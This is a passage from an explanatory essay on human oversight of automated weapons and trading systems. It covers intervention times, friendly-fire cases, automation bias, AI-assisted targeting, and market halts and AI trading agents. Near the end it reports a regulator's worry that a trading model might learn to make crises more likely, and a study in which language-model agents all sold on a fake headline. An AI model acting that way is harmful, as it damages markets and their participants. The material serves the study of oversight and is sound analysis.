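The total is 80 seconds. An engineer can measure the last two steps on a bench and shorten them with a better switch or a faster radio, but they take only 15 of those seconds.

Operators can take minutes or even hours to understand a fault. Scharre notes that operators at Three Mile Island needed eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open. The Apollo 13 astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt, yet they and ground control took 17 minutes to find the source of their strange instrument readings.

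People can also be slow to decide to intervene. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The ship's captain had decided to shoot, so this was not an autonomous weapon, but the Navy's investigation timed the attempt to stop the firing. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the carrier group's legal officer noticed within about a minute of the first launch that there were friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected, and the second passed just behind another.

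TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The U.S. Navy also blamed a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning nobody aboard challenged the mistake firmly enough. A rule letting anyone at a console stop the weapon without anyone else's agreement would help, though a nervous sailor may then stop it during a real attack.

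### Damage potential

Scharre breaks a weapon's damage potential, the harm it could do before a human corrects it, into several factors. One is inherent hazard, which depends on the task and the surroundings. A 2,000-pound bomb is more hazardous than a taser, and either is more hazardous in a town than in a desert. The other factors are the time to correction, the rate of fire, the ammunition on board and the area the weapon can reach.

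If the launcher fires every *i* seconds, carries *M* missiles and takes *T* seconds to halt, the number of wrong shots is roughly the smaller of *T*/*i* and *M*. For example, if it fires every 10 seconds and takes 80 seconds to halt, it fires about eight wrong shots, or six if it carries only six missiles.

In the second case the supervisor stops no missiles, because the sixth and last leaves 50 seconds after the first and the halt takes effect 30 seconds later. Cutting the response time from 80 seconds to 60 would not prevent any launches, but cutting it to 30 would prevent three. Although the launcher has a supervisor, it behaves like a fully autonomous weapon when this fault occurs. If nobody can respond in 30 seconds, the designer could make the launcher pause for confirmation after every two shots. That would limit the damage to two missiles, but it would also slow the defence against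 a real attack.

If the army owns fifty such launchers, all running the same software, and lorries pass all of them that morning, they could fire 300 missiles before anyone halts them. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many machines fail at once. Backups can fail this way too. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami it caused flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators.

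Human gunners also make mistakes, but they rarely all make the same one. Suppose each of fifty gunners independently has a 1% chance of mistaking the lorries for enemy vehicles and firing six missiles. Together they would fire an average of three missiles by mistake, usually none and occasionally six or twelve. If shared software replaced the gunners and had the same 1% chance of error, the average would still be three, but there would be a 1% chance of firing all 300. A buyer who compared average error rates would see no difference between the gunners and the software.

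The army can reduce this risk by updating a few launchers at a time, or by running different software on half of them, although two programs written to the same faulty specification may share its faults. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy found that the problem with its identification system extended beyond cruisers. TWZ reported that an officer described the problem to reporters as "across the board". The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system.

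### Approval for each shot

Scharre compares four weapons that could all use the same seeker to find enemy radars. Suppose the seeker mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones.

| Weapon | What the human decides | What the fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | To fire at a known or likely radar | Hit one wrong radar during a flight of about four and a half minutes |
| Harpy loitering munition | To search an area for radars | Hit one wrong radar at any time in over two and a half hours |
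| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | To attack each radar the drone reports | Hit one wrong radar before the operator can withhold further approval |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | To send the drone on a mission | Hit wrong radars until it has used all its missiles |

A crew that sees a HARM hit the wrong radar can stop firing HARMs. With Harpies, the crew can also stop launching, but it may be unable to recall those already in the air. If ten are searching, they could destroy ten friendly radars because of the same fault. Ten fully autonomous drones with six missiles each could destroy sixty, over an area thousands of miles across.

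Requiring an operator to approve each shot doesn't prevent the first mistake, since the operator may have no information that the seeker lacks. It limits the damage because the operator can learn from that mistake before approving another shot. This works only if the operator finds out about the mistake and is willing to distrust the machine.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. According to MIT Technology Review, its radar tracks objects, its computer classifies them, and crews see the results as icons on a screen. The system needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

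During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. As it began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, and the object did not respond to their electronic friend-or-foe query. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found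 that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. The American investigation found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The British inquiry traced the accident to decisions that others had made long before the crew fired. Programmers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not on those Iraq was likely to have, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to talk to headquarters through a neighbouring battery and had little information about the wider airspace. They had not loaded one of the two sets of identification codes. The Tornado's identification device had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning.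 If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but their training taught them to fire early and trust the system.

Scharre describes the computer's classification, the electronic query and the crew as three independent safeguards that all failed. They were less independent than that suggests, because one dead power supply weakened all three. It prevented a reply to the query, and the missing reply was one of the criteria that made the computer classify the Tornado as a missile. The crew relied on both the reply and the classification.

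Commanders then put the launchers on standby, so that someone would have to take a second look before a Patriot could fire. On April 2 this precaution failed, and a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and investigated the shootdowns, gives one account of the failure in *Patriot Wars* (2017). By his account, radar interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher that became ready fired. The missile's own seeker, searching for the ballistic missile, found White's F/A-18 instead.

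The official summary differs. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded that two batteries and a command centre had each mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Each site's report made the other sites more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, but they may partly fit together because, according to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars close to one another could produce false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft.

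The two accounts suggest different remedies. If Hawley is right, the designers should have ensured that preparing a launcher could never fire it, for instance by returning the system to semi-automatic mode whenever a launcher leaves standby. If Central Command is right, the screens should have shown whether a second report came from independent evidence. A careful designer would make both changes, whichever account is correct.

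The Defense Science Board concluded that operating the Patriot largely automatically suited heavy missile attacks, but not a war with nine enemy missiles and 41,000 allied sorties. The two shootdowns of allied aircraft made up 18% of the Patriot's eleven engagements, though only about one in 20,000 allied sorties. According to *Machine Failing*, testers had already found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or included it in the crews' training.

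After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before crews can get permission, so the rule in effect took the Patriot out of the war. If approval takes longer than the attack, requiring it improves safety only by giving up the defence. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at the areas the Patriot defended.

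### A working system and a mistaken crew

The crew of the USS Vincennes had more time to decide than the Patriot crews. On July 3, 1988, four minutes passed between an Iranian airliner's appearance on the cruiser's radar and the decision to fire. The crew still mistook the airliner for a descending F-14 fighter, although their Aegis system correctly showed it climbing.

A change of track number may explain this. The airliner's number on the screen was 4474, but another American ship, the USS Sides, was tracking it as 4131. According to a reconstruction that *Machine Failing* describes, Aegis merged the two tracks under 4131 and reused 4474 for a US Navy aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier far away. When the crew asked about 4474, they got correct data about the wrong aircraft. Another explanation is that someone read out the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude.

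Neither explanation requires a faulty radar or a lazy crew. Aegis could have warned the crew that it had changed the number, or waited an hour before reusing the old one. Without such a warning, more time might not have helped, because a crew that asked again about 4474 would have received the same misleading answer. Designers should therefore test what operators believe about the target, as well as whether the on-screen data are correct.

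### Why supervisors stop checking

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked Hawley how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, when Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed submarines. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report whenever it jumped twice its usual distance. They began to miss noticeably more of these jumps after about half an hour.

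Reliable machines can make people less attentive. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave 24 volunteers two tasks to do by hand in a simulated cockpit, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about 33% of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about 82%. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. Supervisors are therefore worst placed to catch a machine's faults when they have several jobs and the machine behaves consistently, which is how armies would like to run their weapons.

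In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine instead of checking, on 80 students in a simple flight simulation. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice about 65% of the time, even though fully reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

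In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a much larger experiment. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make a crew's judgement worse.

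None of these volunteers was defending a base, and trained crews might do better or worse. The Patriot's history suggests that training often strengthens the bias. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the officers' ability to keep track of other aircraft. Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. The Army instead cut training and put less experienced people in the crews because it assumed a more automatic system needed less skill. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

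He would keep automatic modes, because crews who check each missile will be overwhelmed when many arrive at once. Too much distrust of the machine can therefore also get people killed. He recommends training on hard and ambiguous cases instead of drills that crews can memorize. The Army now teaches crews to question the computer's classifications, but he reports that similar mistakes still occur in tests when events depart from the script.

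A more accurate classifier can lead to more wrong attacks if its human reviewer becomes less attentive. Suppose software is wrong about 10 targets in every 1,000 and an attentive reviewer catches eight of them, so two get through. An update halves the errors to five, but the reviewer, who now rarely finds a mistake, relaxes and catches only one, so four get through. An army can detect this by adding known false targets to the reviewer's queue, locked so that no one can attack them, and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the Parasuraman experiment is a guide, this may also keep the reviewer alert.

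### How much checking AI-assisted targeting gets

Many armed forces now use AI to propose targets and leave the decision to people. This arrangement is semi-autonomous, but it can come close to autonomy if people approve whatever the AI proposes. On September 16, 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI has a growing role in identifying and recommending targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They did not offer measurements of how long reviewers take.

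Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described in 2024 how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a system that combines sensor data and helps find targets. With it, about 20 people could do work that had taken a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If the corps met that goal with 20 people, each person would have an average of 72 seconds per decision. Reviewers might spend five seconds on obvious cases and have more time for hard ones, but only if they can tell which are hard.

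The best-known claim about how long reviewers spend checking targets is an allegation published by the magazine +972 in April 2024. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each, mostly to confirm that the target was male, although the reviewers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers were right, one reviewer could approve 180 people an hour, about 18 of them wrongly marked, and checking their sex would catch few of those errors.

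American targeting has also drawn suspicion, which Oliverio links to a deadly strike on a school in Iran earlier in 2026. The children's deaths and one side's use of AI in the war do not show that software proposed the school as a target or that a reviewer failed to check it. To establish either, investigators would need records of who or what first proposed the target, what evidence the reviewer was shown, and how much time passed between the evidence appearing on screen and the approval. A buyer can require a targeting system to keep all three.

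### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36 introduced the term to mean that people, not computers, must control decisions about lethal force and be morally responsible for them. The term was popular partly because nobody had defined it precisely. US air-defence systems had long had to operate under "positive human control", which was equally undefined. In Hawley's experience, developers were satisfied with "a warm body at the system's control station".

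Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to turn the phrase into design requirements. They began with a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causes, as long as they can respond to reasons. For an autonomous system they set two necessary conditions:

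- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

Having a person present does not by itself satisfy either condition. Someone who reflexively presses a button when a light comes on has influenced the result, but may lack the information or the time to do anything else. It would be unfair to hold that person fully responsible, and a court might refuse to.

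The drone with the boundary lock fails the tracking condition if a school bus drives into its rectangle, because the commander has a reason not to attack the bus and the drone can't respond to it. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado also failed this condition. Its crew wanted to spare friendly aircraft, but once the Tornado's identification device lost power, the system could no longer respond to the fact that the plane was friendly. Tracing leads to the crew who fired, and also to the people who, with far more time to think, chose the broad criteria and sent the battery to war before its communications equipment arrived.

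An assessor can check a design against the two conditions by asking three questions. Can the supervisor finish all five steps before the weapon does unacceptable harm? Does the supervisor have any evidence that doesn't come from the software being supervised? Has the supervisor ever refused one of the software's proposals, and what happened afterward? The launcher with six missiles fails on the first question, whatever its supervisor's rank or training.

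Critics object that the human approver may be there mainly to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers readied, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command eventually decided not to punish anyone. The Gettysburg's captain lost his command about a month after his ship fired on the jets, although the sailors on watch had not known that their identification system was failing.

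This objection is a good reason to distrust a design that only adds an approval button, but a weaker reason to remove the person. The Navy's investigators found that the captain had enough information to avoid the mistake, and an officer who expects to answer for a decision may make it more carefully. An army can fairly hold people responsible only for what they could have known and changed in the time they had.

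Defenders of military practice reply that critics focus too much on the last few seconds before a weapon fires. Lewis (2018) argues in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a study for the Center for Naval Analyses (a research organisation that works for the US Navy), that common fears about autonomous weapons ignore the larger process in which armed forces use them. People plan missions, gather intelligence, write rules of engagement, train crews and test equipment before anyone fires. Lewis considers the risk behind these fears low and wants governments to look harder at weaknesses elsewhere in the process.

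Legal scholars are similarly divided, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Some think that following NATO's targeting procedures can keep an autonomous weapon under meaningful control. Others say a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

The Tornado case supports Lewis's view of where control is easiest to exercise. Narrower criteria, a complete set of codes or a flight path away from the batteries could each have saved the aircraft without requiring the crew to do more in the one minute they had. But the case also shows that the wider process can fail in several places at once, leaving the crew to discover the failures. Planners also can't respond to a bus that arrives after launch, so a weapon that relies on planning still needs tight limits on time and area.

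Spreading control over many people also makes it harder to trace responsibility for an attack. If forty people contribute, each may reasonably believe that someone else checked whether the building was a school. Lewis recognises that AI could also make targeting decisions more opaque, and compares this to "signature strikes", in which forces attack people because of their pattern of behaviour without knowing who they are. An army that relies on the whole process should therefore name the person responsible for each check and give that person the power to stop the attack. Somebody would have to accept responsibility for putting the launcher at the base into service when its supervisor needs 80 seconds to halt it and its magazine is empty after 50 seconds.

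## Halting automated trading

A trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone notices a fault, and other firms' programs may respond to each order. Exchanges have built automatic halts to deal with this, and they have been tested in real emergencies far more often than the limits on autonomous weapons.

Trading programs can amplify a fall in price even if none of them is faulty. A *stop order* is an instruction to sell once the price drops to a set level. If investors have placed stop orders at $99, $98 and $97, a sale that pushes the price to $99 triggers the first order, which may push the price to $98 and trigger the next. This can happen even though nobody has learned anything new about the company.

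A program that sells a fixed share of the trading volume can also speed itself up. Suppose it sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, and unrelated trading amounts to *B* contracts a minute. If each contract it sells trades *c* times in all before someone keeps it, the program settles at

*S* = 0.09*B* / (1 − 0.09*c*)

contracts a minute. With *B* at 10,000, that is about 990 if each buyer keeps the contract, but about 1,640 if each contract trades five times. Once *c* exceeds about 11, the program never settles and sells more every minute.

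### The crash of May 6, 2010

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their main findings on the crash that September, in a series collected as the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The regulators traced the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Worries about European debt had already driven prices down that day, and there were fewer buyers than usual.

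| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | An asset manager starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, at 9% of the previous minute's volume, whatever the price |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, buy many of them |
| 2:41–2:44 | These traders start selling too, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
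| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then climbs |
| 2:45–3:00 | Many individual shares crash and recover |

The fast traders were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, and the asset manager's program responded by selling faster. The program finished in about 20 minutes. Within the previous 12 months, the same firm had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

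The pause came from a safeguard at CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades. It halts trading when a chain of stop orders would otherwise move the price too far. CME's chairman, Duffy (2010), told the Senate two weeks later that it was set off after the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices briefly widened from 0.25 points to 6.5. During the five-second pause, buyers could enter orders while no sale could push the price lower. The pause didn't need human approval, which nobody could have given in time. It also stopped every E-mini trader at once, whereas no outside authority can stop two armies that way.

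No single pause covered share trading on all exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in some shares, but orders went to other exchanges with even fewer buyers. According to CME Group, shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades afterward. Each exchange's rules made sense on their own but worked badly together, as Perrow's theory of normal accidents would predict.

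CME disputed the regulators' emphasis on the large order. CME Group (2010) called the order genuine hedging, meaning protection against losses elsewhere. Misunderstood Finance (2010) quotes CME as saying that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was being carried out. These figures don't show that the order was unimportant, because most of the other volume came from traders who bought and sold in nearly equal amounts. The asset manager only sold, so its share of the net selling was much larger.

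*The Flash Crash*, a set of slides, reports that on the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders traded in the direction of a price movement for about five seconds and against it after ten. They could therefore add to a fall for a few seconds even in an ordinary market.

In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with *spoofing*, which means placing large orders he planned to cancel, to make others think many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty the next year. But he had switched off his main spoofing program about five minutes before the low, and economists disagree about how much he contributed, though the five-second pause didn't depend on knowing the cause.

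### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the firm lost over $460 million on August 1, 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that the firm had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere in the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The move disconnected the counter from Power Peg, so it would no longer stop the function if it ran again.

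In late July 2012, Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails mentioning an error, "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Customers' orders then reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop.

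Staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, so Power Peg started there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight kept losing money after it halted the program. It had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own, and it had to unwind these positions at bad prices. Its total loss averaged about $10 million per minute that the program ran. Investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

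The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have triggered almost at once. Instead, the firm relied on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but didn't look for other ways its systems could send wrong orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case, the first under the agency's market access rule (SEC, 2013).

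### Who can stop what

Regulators had adopted that rule in November 2010, so Knight's collapse exposed a failure to comply more than a gap in the law. Limits on share prices took longer to develop. Exchanges first responded to the 2010 crash by pausing trading in individual stocks, then replaced those pauses with price bands (SEC, 2019).

| Limit | Threshold | Who or what triggers it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
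| Price band for large companies and some funds | 5% above or below the average price over the last five minutes | The exchange that lists the share, if prices stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | No trades outside the band, then a five-minute pause |
| Price band for most other shares | 10% | The same exchange | The same |
| Market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2 | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous close | Automatic signal to all exchanges | 15 minutes without trading |
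| Market-wide halt, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% | Automatic signal to all exchanges | No trading for the rest of the day |
| Broker's order check | Limits on credit, capital, price and size, which the broker sets | The broker's software | Rejects the order before it reaches the market |
| Kill switch | Usually left to the judgement of whoever holds it | The trading firm, its clearing firm or the exchange, depending on the market | Cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones |

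The LULD ("limit up, limit down") Plan, the exchanges' agreement on price bands, sets wider bands for shares at $3 or less and doubles the bands for large companies in the last 25 minutes of the day. Level 1 and 2 halts don't apply from 3:25 p.m. onward. In 2010 the lowest market-wide threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The crash that year stopped at about 9%, so it didn't trigger a market-wide halt.

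Price bands can prevent extreme trades without stopping trading. If the price moves back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading doesn't pause. If a company's value has really changed, trading pauses and then resumes around a new price.

The market access rule puts the order check under the broker's direct control and requires the broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. A clearing firm, which guarantees payment for trades, often has its own kill switch because it would bear the loss if a trader went bankrupt. This is better than relying on the trader alone, who may hope to recover the loss in the next few minutes.

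### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide halt stopped trading four times as the coronavirus spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and their advisers, concluded that all four halts had worked as intended and seemed to calm the market. Every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the worst day, March 16, 2020, the index reached the 7% loss that triggers a halt one second after the market opened, and it still finished 12% down. The halt isn't meant to prevent a large fall when investors have good reason to think that companies are worth less.

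The halts had a weakness in futures trading, which CME stopped by hand after its staff heard the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts traded in these gaps. Exchanges and trading firms also did most of the review, so they were judging their own rules.

In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (2017), SEC economists Moise and Flaherty found less favourable results for price bands when they compared them with the earlier single-share pauses. Under the bands, trading pauses became rarer for large companies but more common for smaller ones, and exchanges had to cancel just as many clearly erroneous trades.

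### When halts disrupted prices

On August 24, 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times. Exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like a company's, accounted for 1,058 of these pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns, because when the fund is too cheap, traders buy it and sell those shares. That morning they often couldn't tell what the shares were worth. Five minutes after the market opened, the NYSE had started trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it listed, according to an SEC staff summary reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Pauses in trading of the funds themselves made it even harder to bring prices back into line.

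The delayed opening also kept the market-wide halt from starting. The halt required a 7% fall in the S&P 500, but the official index used Friday's closing prices for stocks that hadn't started trading yet. It showed a fall of only 5.2%, while a large fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%. The fault was in the measurement rather than the limit, as with the drone's boundary lock when it has a false position.

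Restarting trading was another problem. One market participant complained that a five-minute pause was sometimes too short for prices to settle, so exchanges soon had to pause some funds again (InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*). Eric Noll, who ran the broker Convergex, told an SEC committee that *market makers*, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, had often stayed out of the auctions that reopened trading (SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*).

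Some bands were also centred on the wrong price. If a fund had no trades when the market opened, exchanges centred its band halfway between the best buying and selling offers. Suppose a fund was worth $98, but frightened traders offered only $60 to buy it and $100 to sell it. The midpoint was $80, so a 20% band would have forbidden any trade above $96, including one at $98. In July 2016 exchanges began using the previous day's closing price in such cases. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) found that pauses in these securities then became less common, although some securities instead spent long periods with the best buying or selling offer outside the band.

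### Europe's crash of May 2022

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell shares worth $58 million. He typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order worth $444 billion. According to British regulators, who fined the bank almost £62 million in 2024, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program that would sell it in pieces over the day. The program sold $1.4 billion of European shares before the trader cancelled the order, and the main Stockholm index briefly fell about 8%.

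The software had listed 711 warnings in a window that showed the trader only the first 18 lines, and he could dismiss them all without scrolling down. No hard block rejected the whole order, though no trader at the bank could plausibly have meant to sell $444 billion of shares.

The crash also showed how much depends on the broker in Europe, which has no continent-wide halt like the American one. Each exchange sets its own thresholds for pausing individual shares. A halt can limit the damage from a mistaken order, but of these safeguards, only the order check can prevent the order from reaching the market.

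### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Critics argue that a known threshold can cause the panic it is supposed to stop, a problem economists call the *magnet effect*. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) explains that investors who fear they won't be able to sell after a 7% fall may hurry to sell at 6%.

The most striking example comes from China, which in January 2016 began pausing trading for 15 minutes after the market fell 5% and closing it for the day after a 7% fall. Once trading resumed after a pause, investors could sell only until the market fell another two percentage points. The market closed early on two of the first four days, once after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators then withdrew the rules. The American thresholds leave six points between the first halt and the second.

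Evidence from the American halts is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold in March 2020, but that it was hard to know what would have happened without a halt. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study published by the exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile right after trading resumed, but that buyers returned to the shares that had fallen most.

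Four halts in ten days are not much evidence, and on March 16 traders had only one second to rush to trade before the halt. Price limits on single shares provide many more cases. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading calmed as shares approached their daily limits, especially after falls. Tests for the SEC found that American shares became harder to trade when they reached their price bands, but by about as much as after other large price movements. The magnet effect is probably real when thresholds are close together, as they were in China, but there is little sign that it makes the American halts do more harm than good.

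### AI agents that trade alike

Regulators now worry that many AI trading agents will react to events in the same way. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also warned that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the Bank was warning publicly that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI agents. By September the broker Robinhood had reported over 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade.

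Similar behaviour isn't always dangerous. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reviews Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more models took part, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value, even though the models acted alike. But these models could judge the true value accurately, so their similar trades moved the price towards it.

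Wang and Saxena gave three language models the same fake headline, and all three sold everything they held. The models did the same when given the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market, 400 agents that made decisions like these crashed the price in every run. Even without a fake headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash like the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

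The American five-minute trading pause didn't start in any of 300 simulated runs with the fake headline, because the agents sold everything within a single decision cycle and the pause starts only after prices have stayed at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Two other safeguards prevented the damage: an automatic order freeze that took effect without waiting for the language model, and hard loss limits enforced outside the model. Both follow the same principle as a drone's separate safety processor. These results depend on how many shares the simulated agents held and how many buyers there were.

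Wang and Saxena also examined 15 academic designs for trading agents. None described a way to halt trading without consulting the language model, and none of the seven with published code enforced a loss limit outside the model. Most real orders would still have to pass a broker's checks, but those checks screen for orders that are too large for the customer or the broker. If 150,000 agents each sold $10,000 of the same stock, they would sell $1.5 billion without any customer placing a suspiciously large order.

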